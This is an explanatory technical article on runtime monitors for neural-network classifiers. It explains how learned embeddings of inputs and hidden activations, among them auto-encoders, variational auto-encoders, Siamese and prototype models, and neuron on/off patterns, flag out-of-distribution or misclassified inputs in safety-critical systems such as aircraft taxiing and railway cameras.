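# Monitoring neural networks at runtime with learned embeddings of their inputs and activations

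## What does a runtime monitor watch, and what is it meant to catch?

A runtime monitor runs alongside a neural network in use, called the monitored network, and accepts or flags each of its outputs. Safety engineers used simpler monitors long before neural networks. A factory robot, for example, can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser senses, and stop if the gap is too small. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of rule to explain why networks that interpret camera images need a different kind of monitor. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what separates a correctly recognised pedestrian from a missed one. The builders of a learned monitor instead use data to derive a description of normal inputs or of normal activity inside the network, and the monitor raises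 an alarm when a new case departs from that description.

### One image through a small classifier

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a digit classifier small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is an image from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. Two convolutional layers apply small filters across the grid that respond to local patterns such as strokes and bends. Four more layers reduce the result to 320 numbers, then 160, then 80, then 40. Each of those numbers is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, with negative sums set to zero. All these intermediate layers are called hidden layers, and the vector of numbers a hidden layer produces for an image is called its activations. A last layer turns the 40 activations into ten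 scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the output. The network correctly classified 98.81% of the validation images, which were not used to train it.

Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k is the score for class k. Because the exponential grows fast, a digit that scores 5 while the other nine score 0 gets a probability of 94.3%, and one that scores 10 gets 99.96%. The ten probabilities must add up to one, and none of them is for "not a digit", so a letter of the alphabet still gets a digit's label. The top probability reflects only how far that digit outscored the others.

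A confident output can be wrong, and often is. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average top probability of 91%. On real digits that the classifier got wrong, the average was 86%. Better networks have not removed the problem. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, report a digit classifier with a test error of 0.67%. Its top probability averaged 99.47% on digits and 82.18% on handwritten characters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST to letters, although some letters do look like digits. On noise images the same network averaged about 11%, close to the 10% it would give if it rated all ten digits equally likely, so over-confidence depends a good deal on the kind of unfamiliar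 input. With small colour photographs, the top probabilities can be even closer to 1. *ADS-C* (2026) gives a median above 0.99999 for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark.

### The monitor as a second system

A monitor computes an alarm score s(x) for each case x and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) is at most τ, the system accepts the network's output. If it is higher, the system discards the output, alerts a person or switches to a safe fallback. Engineers usually build the monitor after training the network, by running the training data through the network again and fitting a description of normal cases to what they record. They use only normal cases because they rarely have a representative set of failures to learn from.

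Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish detectors built into the network from "wrappers", which are separate algorithms around it. A wrapper gives an independent judgement and can be tailored to the task, but it requires running a second algorithm. Most of the monitors discussed below are wrappers.

A monitor can read the input, the activations, the output, or some mixture of these. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor designed for small embedded chips, reads eight numbers drawn from all three places:

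- the mean and standard deviation of the input
- the mean activation in the first convolutional layer and the share of activations there that are zero
- the largest activation in a later layer
- the top probability, its margin over the runner-up, and the entropy of the output (how evenly the probability is spread)

Eight summary numbers take little computation, which is why they are used in hardware, but a cat and a lorry can easily have the same average brightness. Using every pixel or every activation instead makes normality hard to describe, because there are hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most learned monitors therefore assume that normal cases lie near a surface, called the manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, almost none of the ways to fill a 28-by-28 grid look like a digit, and the ones that do are related. A 7 remains a 7 if it is slanted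 a little or its stroke is thickened. Small changes like these move the picture along the manifold, but scrambling its pixels moves it off.

An embedding is a learned map from an input or an activation vector to a new vector in which normal cases are easier to describe. Tang and colleagues train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a vector and rebuilds it from the compressed form, to represent each small image by 256 numbers. They used it to generate difficult training examples, but a monitor can use the same kind of map. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) mapped CIFAR-10 training images into two dimensions. The result was what one hopes to see, with correctly classified images in compact clusters and misclassified ones mostly outside them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues warn, however, against trusting intuitions from such pictures.

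Two common measures of alarm scores are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a low top probability as their alarm signal and got an AUROC of 85% at telling printed letters from handwritten digits. Confidence is evidently too high in absolute terms but still helps identify abnormal cases. FPR95 is the share of abnormal cases that the monitor accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal cases. Tang and colleagues tested the same signal on an ordinary classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, and found an FPR95 of 52.77% for nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection.

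### Three targets

Both measures depend on a definition of "abnormal". In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings that different research communities had studied under overlapping names.

A case may fall outside the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. Dario and colleagues define this domain for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Its conditions include clear daylight, a fully visible runway, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle within 10 degrees of level. A monitor can use other sensors to check position and attitude against these limits before the network processes the image.

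An input may meet all those conditions and still be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not the correct answers. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night; in their notation, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Semantic shift changes what the inputs contain. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a dog crosses the road in front of a car whose network never learned a class for dogs. They call an unseen class "novelty" and use "semantic shift" only for known objects that appear in unusual ways, such as an overturned truck. Dario and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both.

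Out-of-model-scope inputs are those on which the monitored network is wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which f(x) equals the true answer. Replacing the network changes the scope, even if the task and training data stay the same.

The traffic-sign detector for European roads that Hodge and colleagues use as an example can fail in all of these ways. A Chinese sign is outside its operating conditions. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail on some other sign only because of the settings its engineers chose for training.

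A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly, although much of the literature has treated "unlike the training data" and "wrong" as the same thing. Guérin and colleagues give an example of each. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs until their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%. The network still correctly labelled one of the most heavily brightened pictures as a cat, so an alarm there would have rejected a correct answer. It also labelled an ordinary, unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship, an error that a monitor looking only for unfamiliar inputs has no basis for flagging.

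Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts all others, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. Even when the unfamiliar images all belonged to new classes, so that every answer on them was wrong, the detector in most cases missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse under covariate shift and deliberate attacks. The result also depends on the mix of images, and the detector may catch a much smaller share of errors in a realistic mix. Suppose a network errs on 6.3% of familiar images and one image in a hundred belongs to a new class. Out of 10,000 images, the network will get 100 wrong because they belong to new classes and about 624 familiar ones wrong. The detector catches only the first 100, or about 14% of the total.

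For this reason Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, follows them. The argument seems right for evaluation, but it leaves open how to build a monitor. The true answer is unknown at runtime, so no monitor can observe the model's scope directly, and departure from normal cases remains one of the few signals available. If the aim is to catch errors, though, training images that the network itself gets wrong should not count as normal. Guérin and colleagues found 127 such images among 50,000. Leaving them out took almost no effort and raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with precision steady at 68%.

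Researchers do not yet agree on the terms. Guérin and colleagues treat "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-model-scope" as two ways of scoring the same monitor. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by what they read, and place those that read activations or outputs under model scope because an anomaly there could come from the data or the network. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, define an input as out-of-model-scope when the activations lack the features that the network relies on for its task. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at distinguishing images with a runway from images without one, but this test does not show how well it detects large errors on images where the runway is clearly visible. From here on, "out-of-model-scope" means that the network is wrong.

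### Robustness in two senses

For these monitors, a network is robust if it keeps giving correct answers as its inputs move away from the training data, and the monitor flags cases where it may not. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a different property, input-output robustness, which requires similar inputs to get similar outputs. Formally, any two inputs within a distance ε of each other must have outputs within δ of each other. The monitor stores the network's past decisions and searches them for an earlier input that was close to the new one but got a different answer. It needs neither the training data nor the activations.

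The two kinds of monitor can disagree. A network that labels every frog a ship is consistent, so the check by Gupta and colleagues doesn't flag it. The check also doesn't flag a single strange input with no earlier neighbour. But two nearly identical handwritten digits, one a 3 and the other a 5, can violate its condition even when the network classifies both correctly.

### From recorded firings to learned embeddings

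The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their main detector used only the network's output, though they also tried adding a component that reconstructed the input. Two years after their work, Cheng and colleagues recorded which neurons fired for correctly classified training images. Their monitor issued a warning when a new image produced an unseen pattern, such as when the network labeled a scooter a car. Guérin and colleagues recount that by 2020 other groups had fitted Gaussian distributions to activations, drawn boxes around them, and used a variational (probabilistic) auto-encoder to detect abnormal rain in a simulator. Recent monitors learn more of the representation themselves. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis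 of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a separate monitor network that extracts 112 features from the activations at each measuring point and passes them through further layers to a single output. Valentin and colleagues break the activations of their landing network down into 512 learned features, of which their monitor needs to check only 34.

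## How is an embedding of normal inputs learned?

Engineers can build an embedding of normal inputs from the training inputs alone, without labels or access to the monitored network. The usual tool is the auto-encoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder E turns an input x into a latent vector z = E(x) that contains fewer numbers than x, and the decoder D turns z back into a vector of the original size, x̂ = D(z). Both networks start with random weights. For each training input, the training program measures the distance between x and x̂, for example as the sum of squared differences ‖x − x̂‖², then adjusts both networks' weights slightly to reduce it. After many passes through the data, the decoder can rebuild typical training inputs quite well, and the set of all its possible outputs forms a surface in the input space, called the learned manifold.

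The compression matters because an auto-encoder whose latent vector is as long as its input can copy whatever it receives. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, varied the length of the latent vector from 2 numbers up to about the size of the input. They trained each auto-encoder on images of a single MNIST digit and used the other nine digits as abnormal cases, with reconstruction error as the alarm score. With zeros as the normal digit, FPR95 was 24% for a latent vector of 2 numbers, 4% for 8 numbers and 76% for 128. Two numbers are probably too few to describe how handwritten zeros vary, so the auto-encoder distorts even ordinary zeros. With 128, it can rebuild many digits it was not trained on. However, FPR95 fell back to 22% at 256 numbers, so the trend was not smooth and the length has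 to be found by trial.

The latent vector keeps the information that most reduces the average reconstruction error. In images, this means large shapes, overall brightness and other features that recur across the training set. The auto-encoder discards fine texture, noise and rare details first. A squared error over pixels gives every pixel the same weight, so leaving out a distant pedestrian who covers 20 pixels of a street scene adds little to the loss. The loss does not depend on which details the monitored network relies on.

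### Off the surface, or far along it

A two-dimensional example helps distinguish two ways an input can be unusual. Suppose all normal points lie on the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). An auto-encoder with a single latent number can encode a point (x₁, x₂) as z = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and decode it as (z, z), which reconstructs every normal point exactly.

The point (1, −1) has a latent number of 0, in the middle of the normal range, but the decoder returns (0, 0), which is 1.41 away from the original. Reconstruction error flags this point because it measures how far an input lies from the manifold. Latent density does not, because it measures how common a position on the manifold is among normal inputs. The point (5, 5) lies on the same straight line, so the decoder returns it without any error. Only latent density flags it, because its latent number is five times as large as that of any training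 point.

Denouden and colleagues found cases like (5, 5) among real digits and added a second measurement to catch them. Their score is

novelty(x) = α · D_M(E(x)) + β · ℓ(x, D(E(x))),

where ℓ is the reconstruction error and D_M is the Mahalanobis distance of the latent vector from the mean latent vector of the training data:

D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data's latent vectors. The weights α and β divide each measurement by its standard deviation on held-out normal images, so neither outweighs the other.

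The combination usually helped. With threes as the normal digit, FPR95 fell from 72% to 41%, and with sevens from 39% to 21%. These comparisons used the latent length that worked best for reconstruction error alone, so they do not favour the combined score. With fives, however, where that length was 2, FPR95 rose from 27% to 66%. One mean and one covariance matrix describe a single oval cloud of points. No term in a plain auto-encoder's loss gives the latent vectors that shape, so they may instead form a crescent or several separate clumps.

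### Giving the latent space a known shape

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational auto-encoder, which adds such a term. For each latent coordinate, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ rather than a single value. Together these define a distribution over plausible latent vectors, written q(z|x). During training, the program samples z from this distribution by computing z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution, and passes z to the decoder. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, ordinary gradient-based training can still adjust μ and σ.

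The loss for one input has two terms:

L(x) = −E_{z∼q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first is the expected reconstruction loss, averaged over random draws of z. If the decoder's output is the centre of a normal distribution with variance s², this term equals the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² divided by 2s², plus a constant. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the cloud for x with a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, which is normally a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. For these distributions it has an exact formula:

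KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The penalty is zero for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It rises to 2 if the mean moves to 2, and to 4.5 if the mean moves to 3. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the penalty is about 1.8.

The two terms have opposing effects on the latent space. Reconstruction improves when different inputs have small clouds that lie far apart, because the decoder can then tell from z which input to rebuild. On its own, this term would scatter the clouds with empty gaps between them, and a position in the latent space would be a poor measure of how normal an input is. The KL term draws all the clouds towards the origin and widens them until they overlap. Similar inputs then end up as neighbours, since confusing two similar images adds little reconstruction error, and a point between two training inputs usually decodes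 to something plausible. If the KL term dominates, every input gets nearly the same cloud and the decoder returns a blurred average. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains that the variance s² sets the balance between the two terms. A smaller s² gives squared error more weight.

The sum of the terms also has a meaning in probability. For any input,

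log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) = E_{z∼q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The right-hand side is the loss with its sign reversed. A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most log p(x), the log of the probability density that the model assigns to the input. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the density of the training data.

The KL term makes the latent vectors of normal inputs roughly follow a distribution chosen in advance. Engineers can then score a position on the manifold with a short formula instead of fitting a mean and covariance afterwards. The term also leaves less room in the latent vector for detail that distinguishes one input from another, which reduces sharpness somewhat.

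### A confidence score for a taxiing aircraft

In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed an early use of such a model in safety engineering. Engineers judge conventional software against an abstract model of what it should do. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed learning this abstract model from an image classifier's training data, using a variational auto-encoder's manifold as a compact description of the inputs the system is supposed to handle. They used the manifold to measure how thorough a set of tests is, to generate new tests and to monitor the system in operation.

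Their monitor encodes each new input as a latent vector z of κ numbers and computes a confidence that the input is in-distribution:

conf(z) = (∏ᵢ exp(−zᵢ²/2))^(1/κ) = exp(−‖z‖²/(2κ)).

Each factor is the height of the standard normal curve at zᵢ, scaled so that its peak is 1, and raising the product to the power 1/κ gives the geometric mean of the factors. With κ = 2, the latent vector (0, 0) gets a confidence of 1, (1, 1) gets 0.61 and (3, 3) gets 0.01. One minus the confidence can serve as an alarm score s(x) that rises with abnormality.

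Taking the mean keeps the score from shrinking towards zero as the number of coordinates grows, but it also dilutes a single extreme value. The point (6, 0) gets a confidence of about 0.0001, while a point with one 6 and thirty-one zeros gets 0.57. The formula also ignores reconstruction error. In the diagonal line example, the point (1, −1) would get the highest possible confidence because its latent number is 0.

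Byun and Rayadurgam built the monitor into a prototype of an autonomous taxiing system for aircraft. They report that it produced confidence scores in real time with moderate extra computation. Their evidence for the scores is four camera frames: a normal view, the end of the runway, a stretch with skid marks and the edge of the runway. The scores roughly matched how common each kind of view was in the training data. They gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with the steering network's errors, so the prototype does not show how well the monitor detects trouble. They left better ways to evaluate the scores to future work.

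The prototype is probably the one in Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, since Byun and Rayadurgam co-wrote a paper on that project. A neural network estimated the position of the centre line from camera images to steer the aircraft. Three conventional monitors used GPS, edge detection in the images and inertial sensors to estimate how far the aircraft had strayed, and the system could slow or stop the aircraft based on their estimates. The learned confidence monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, to help the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. This is a cautious way to use an unproven monitor, although a wrongly high confidence score could still let the aircraft resume too early. In one demonstration, the engineers deliberately trained the steering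 network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitoring system as a whole intervened in time, but the demonstration doesn't show how much the confidence score contributed.

Byun and Rayadurgam's other experiments give better evidence that the latent space captures real features of the inputs. They trained a variational auto-encoder with eight latent coordinates on MNIST and divided each coordinate into three ranges of equal probability, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. Test images of any one digit landed in only 14% to 30% of the cells, while images of all ten digits together landed in 84%. A common alternative measure of coverage, the share of the classifier's neurons that a set of tests activates, was about 73% for each digit alone and for all ten together. The auto-encoder was trained without labels, but its cells were strongly associated with the digits (0.83 on a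 scale from 0 to 1, against 0.13 for the neurons).

The test generator revealed a limit on what a monitor can detect with any such map. Byun and Rayadurgam drew random latent vectors from the prior, decoded them into digit images and gave the images to a classifier with 99.15% accuracy. The classifier made 1,000 apparent errors on about 300,000 images. Byun and Rayadurgam checked these by hand and judged 663 to be genuine errors on odd-looking digits that a person could still read. All 663 images were decoded from samples of the prior, which a latent-density score treats as normal. Like the ordinary frog photograph that a classifier labelled a ship, they were in-distribution but out-of-model-scope.

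### Training on distances between classes

A variational auto-encoder arranges inputs by appearance, which suits handwritten digits because images of the same digit mostly look alike. It suits traffic signs less well, because signs for 60 and 80 km/h differ in a few strokes, while photographs of the same sign in sunshine and at dusk can differ in almost every pixel. If labels are available, engineers can instead train an embedding in which distance reflects class membership.

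Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance monitoring of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems using inductive conformal prediction*, compared two ways to do this. A Siamese network processes two inputs with identical copies of one network and produces two embedding vectors, r₁ and r₂. With d for the Euclidean distance between them, the contrastive loss is

L = y · d(r₁, r₂) + (1 − y) · max(0, m − d(r₁, r₂)),

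where y is 1 if the inputs belong to the same class and 0 if they do not. (The paper's text swaps these two values, which would push members of a class apart.) A pair from the same class adds to the loss until the two vectors coincide. A pair from different classes adds to it only while the vectors are closer than the margin m, so training does not waste effort on classes that are already well separated.

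A triplet network compares three inputs: an anchor with vector r, another member of its class with vector r⁺, and a member of a different class with vector r⁻. Its loss is

L = max(d(r, r⁺) − d(r, r⁻) + m, 0).

Suppose the margin is 1 and the anchor is 0.4 from an input of the same class. If an input of another class is 0.9 from the anchor, the loss is 0.5, and training moves that input away from the anchor or the same-class input closer to it. If the input of the other class is 2 away, the loss is zero and the triplet changes nothing. The loss depends on the difference between the two distances, so a class can stay somewhat spread out as long as other classes are farther away. As training continues, most random triplets already have zero loss and no longer improve the network. For the traffic signs, Boursinos and Koutsoukos therefore searched for hard triplets, in which the input of the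 other class was closer to the anchor than the input of the same class.

They used three datasets. The first contains 5,456 readings from a wall-following robot with 24 ultrasound sensors, each labelled with one of four movements, and the embedding reduces each reading to 8 numbers. The second has 7,501 one-second speech clips from five political leaders, with household noise added, and the embedding reduces each clip's 8,000 frequency components to 32 numbers. The third is a German benchmark of 26,640 traffic-sign images in 43 classes, and the embedding reduces each resized image from 27,648 numbers to 128.

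Boursinos and Koutsoukos used the silhouette to measure how well the classes separated. A case's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own class and b is its average distance to the nearest other class. A value near 1 means tight clusters that are far apart. On held-out traffic signs, the average was 0.72 for the Siamese network, 0.43 for the triplet network, 0.24 for the activations in the next-to-last layer of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, and −0.23 for raw pixels.

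Better clusters did not always produce a better monitor. For each possible label, the monitor computes a score for how badly the input fits, and it keeps every label it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. If more than one label remains, it rejects the input and sends a request for help. One scoring method divides the input's distance to the label's class centre by its distance to the nearest other centre. An input 0.5 from the centre of the 60 km/h signs and 2 from the nearest other centre scores 0.25 for "60". Another method finds the most similar training examples and counts how many have a different label. The table shows the share of test inputs left with more than one label at a target error rate of 2%.

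| Embedding and score | Robot | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese, class centres | 13.4% | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Triplet, class centres | 84.6% | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary classifier, class centres | 55.9% | 61.9% | 62.8% |
| Siamese, nearest neighbours | 100% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Triplet, nearest neighbours | 100% | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary classifier, nearest neighbours | 36.3% | 2.5% | 0% |

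The Siamese embedding was far better than the ordinary classifier's activations when used with class centres, but worse on all three datasets when used with nearest neighbours. (The 100% entries probably reflect how coarse a count of neighbours is as a score.) Distance training mainly helps by letting a single centre represent a whole class, which saves a modest amount of memory. On traffic signs, the Siamese monitor with class centres used 38 megabytes, and the ordinary classifier with nearest neighbours used 70. Both took 0.6 milliseconds per image, and the ordinary classifier left no input with more than one label. Almost any compact embedding is better than raw pixels, for which the neighbour search took 654 milliseconds and 8.9 gigabytes.

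Distance training keeps what distinguishes the labelled classes and discards much of the variation within each class, including differences in lighting, wear and viewing angle, some of which could have revealed a covariate shift. The losses also don't constrain where an input from an unknown class lands. If it lands equally far from all centres, its score is 1 for every label and the monitor may well rule them all out, but if it lands next to one centre, it passes as a perfect example of that class. Boursinos and Koutsoukos suggest that an empty set of labels may indicate an out-of-distribution input, but their results do not test this because all their test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs. They also warn that classes with few training examples may not form good clusters, and rare classes are often the important ones in safety work.

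### Prototypes for a railway camera

Some methods combine the two kinds of training, using labels to organise the latent space and a decoder to make it retain what the inputs look like. In 2022, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues built *ProtoVAE*, a variational auto-encoder that classifies images by their similarity to learned prototypes. A prototype is a point in the latent space that represents a typical member of a class, and the decoder can turn it into a picture for people to inspect. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design for the German railways. Its model is both the classifier and the monitor, rather than a monitor added to a separate classifier.

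The encoder maps an image to a latent vector, and the model measures the distance d from that vector to the nearest prototype of each class. It converts each distance into a class score, −(d/α)^β, and applies softmax. Orglmeister and colleagues set α and β to 2, so the score is −d²/4. Because this curve is almost flat near the prototype, training pulls distant latent vectors strongly toward their prototype but hardly pulls those already close, so they can keep the differences that the decoder needs. Orglmeister and colleagues call this an enclosing restriction. In the earlier ProtoVAE, the pull was strongest near the prototype, which risked collapsing a whole class into a point.

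The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

- a classification loss, −log P(y|x), which draws each latent vector towards a prototype of the correct class and away from the others
- a KL divergence between the encoder's cloud for x and a standard-width normal distribution centred on the nearest prototype of the correct class, in place of a single prior centred on zero
- a reconstruction loss called LPIPS, which compares the original and rebuilt images through the features of a pre-trained vision network instead of pixel by pixel
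- an orthonormality loss, which spreads out the prototypes within a class

The fourth term had no effect on the published results. It subtracts the average of a class's prototypes from each prototype before comparing them, and all the experiments used one prototype per class because more did not help. A single prototype is its own average, so the subtraction leaves zero and the term is constant. The third term made a visible difference. Models trained with squared pixel error produced blurred images for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas LPIPS preserved more of the content and made unfamiliar inputs easier to tell apart by their reconstructions.

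For detection, Orglmeister and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with a score based on distances to the prototypes. They rescale both using held-out normal data and, in the main tests, take the larger of the two, so that either can raise an alarm. One of their distance scores is the top softmax probability, which works for inputs that fall between classes but not for those far from all of them. An input at distances 1 and 3 from two prototypes gets a top probability of 88%, and one halfway between them gets 50%. One at distances 11 and 13 gets more than 99.99%, even though it is far from both. Their alternative score, the distance to the predicted class's prototype divided by the sum of the distances to all prototypes, avoids this flaw, rising from 0.25 for the first input to 0.46 for the last.

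The railway data came from a camera on a commuter train in normal operation. An automatic detector proposed objects, and people checked the labels, which left 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 false detections that contained neither. Orglmeister and colleagues used the false detections only for testing, as the out-of-distribution cases. The model reached an AUROC of 87.9% with the distance share and 88.8% with the top probability, each combined with reconstruction error. It classified people and trains with about 99.5% accuracy. The false detections are more realistic test cases than images from an unrelated dataset, because a real detector made these mistakes on the same track. However, the images of people and trains are unusually uniform, with similar camera angles and little variation in weather or light.

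The method did much worse on more varied images. Its AUROC was at least 99.9% with MNIST as the normal data, but on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes of small photographs, it was 65.3% for unfamiliar images that resembled the normal ones and 74.2% for more distant ones. A nearest-neighbour method on an ordinary classifier's features reached 79.9% and 82.2%. The method also classified only 48.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 77.1% for that classifier. On ImageNet, its AUROC for similar-looking unfamiliar images was 69.6%. The newer detector *DisCoPatch* (2025) reached 95.0% on public benchmarks of similar-looking unfamiliar images, the harder kind to detect, with a model of only 25 megabytes.

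Orglmeister and colleagues suspect that classification and the description of normal data interfere with each other when they share one latent space. In *ProtoGMVAE*, Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that reconstruction pulls images that look alike together, while classification pushes them apart if they belong to different classes. Their model uses two latent variables. One holds the probabilities that an image belongs to each of several Gaussian distributions, whose centres serve as prototypes, and the model classifies from these probabilities alone. The other describes the image's appearance and feeds the decoder. Prototypes are not assigned to classes in advance, and one prototype can represent several classes.

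Training with labels can remove differences between inputs from an embedding, as a test with MNIST shows. Blanchard and colleagues trained both designs to tell odd digits from even ones, with 20 prototypes each and no labels for the individual digits. Most of ProtoVAE's prototypes decoded into abstract shapes, because the task did not require it to keep a 3 distinct from a 7. The new model's prototypes included all ten digits. The tradeoff was slightly lower accuracy in ordinary classification, 82.0% against 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% against 99.4% on MNIST. Blanchard and colleagues designed the model to explain classifications and judged its prototypes by accuracy, diversity and fidelity to the training data. It is still an open question whether keeping the two spaces apart also improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

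## How are a network's hidden activations modelled?

An auto-encoder trained on camera images learns how the images normally look, but not what the monitored network does with them. The network's hidden activations contain that information, and reading them adds little computation because the network already produces them. The choice of layer matters a good deal, because a monitor can only detect differences that are still present in the layer it reads.

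### Choosing a layer

In an image network, early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and later layers to parts of objects and whole classes. Cheng and colleagues monitored the last hidden layer of their digit classifier, which had 40 neurons, to record which high-level features were present. Most later monitors also read the last hidden layer or the output.

To check whether this is the best place, Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed a score called energy for every layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

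E_l(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ),

where the aᵢ are the activations of layer l. The larger the activations, the lower the energy. At the output, energy gave an average AUROC of 87.6% for unfamiliar images that resembled the training data and 91.2% for more distant ones. The best hidden layer reached 90.3% and 96.0%. For semantic shift, the best layers tended to be late in the network. For corruptions such as noise and blur, early layers also did well.

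These figures are upper limits, because Guglielmo and Masana picked the best layer after seeing the results on the abnormal images. They also chose the direction of the score with hindsight, since in some layers unfamiliar images had lower energy than familiar ones. When they combined the energies of all layers without using abnormal images, the best of three methods reached only 85.1% and 89.0%, which is worse than using the output alone. A good layer exists, but engineers can't easily tell in advance which one it is. By contrast, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, select a few complementary layers without abnormal data, using a criterion based on entropy. They report improvements of up to 10% on distant unfamiliar images and over 7% on similar ones.

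Engineers also have to reduce each layer to a vector of manageable size. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, applies 2,048 filters at 49 positions and so produces about 100,000 numbers. Averaging each filter's responses over the positions leaves 2,048 numbers. A filter that responds with 10 at one position and 0 at the other 48 then averages 0.2, so the signal from a small object can almost vanish. Taking the maximum keeps the 10 but doesn't show how widespread the response was. Vision transformers offer another option. ViT-B/16, for example, cuts an image into 196 patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch and for an extra position, the [CLS] token, where it gathers information about the whole image. A monitor can read only the [CLS] token.

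Activations may differ more between a normal cat and a normal lorry than between a normal lorry and a strange one. Many monitors therefore model each class's activations separately and use the network's prediction to choose which class to compare an input with. If the network labels a frog as a ship, the monitor compares the frog's activations with those of ships, so it may notice the error even though frogs are a familiar class. Other monitors compare each input with every class and use the closest match. Monitors also differ in which training examples they model: all of them together, only those the network classified correctly, or the correct and misclassified ones as separate groups.

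### On/off patterns and boxes

The 2018 monitor by Cheng and colleagues, which warns of unseen firing patterns, describes activations in nearly the simplest way possible. It turns the 40 activations into 40 bits, 1 for each neuron above zero and 0 for the others, and stores a separate set of patterns for each class. The monitor can require an exact match or also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. If the only stored pattern were 001, allowing one difference would add 101, 011 and 000.

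The last column of the table follows from the other figures and the digit classifier's error rate of 1.19%.

| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | about 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that nearly one in three warnings from the most tolerant version is correct. But that version misses five out of six errors. On a traffic-sign classifier, they monitored only the stop-sign class and used 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. With no differences allowed, the monitor flagged 33% of the images. With three allowed, it flagged 4.6%, and more than half of those were errors. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images with 11 warnings and 6 errors, so the evidence is weak.

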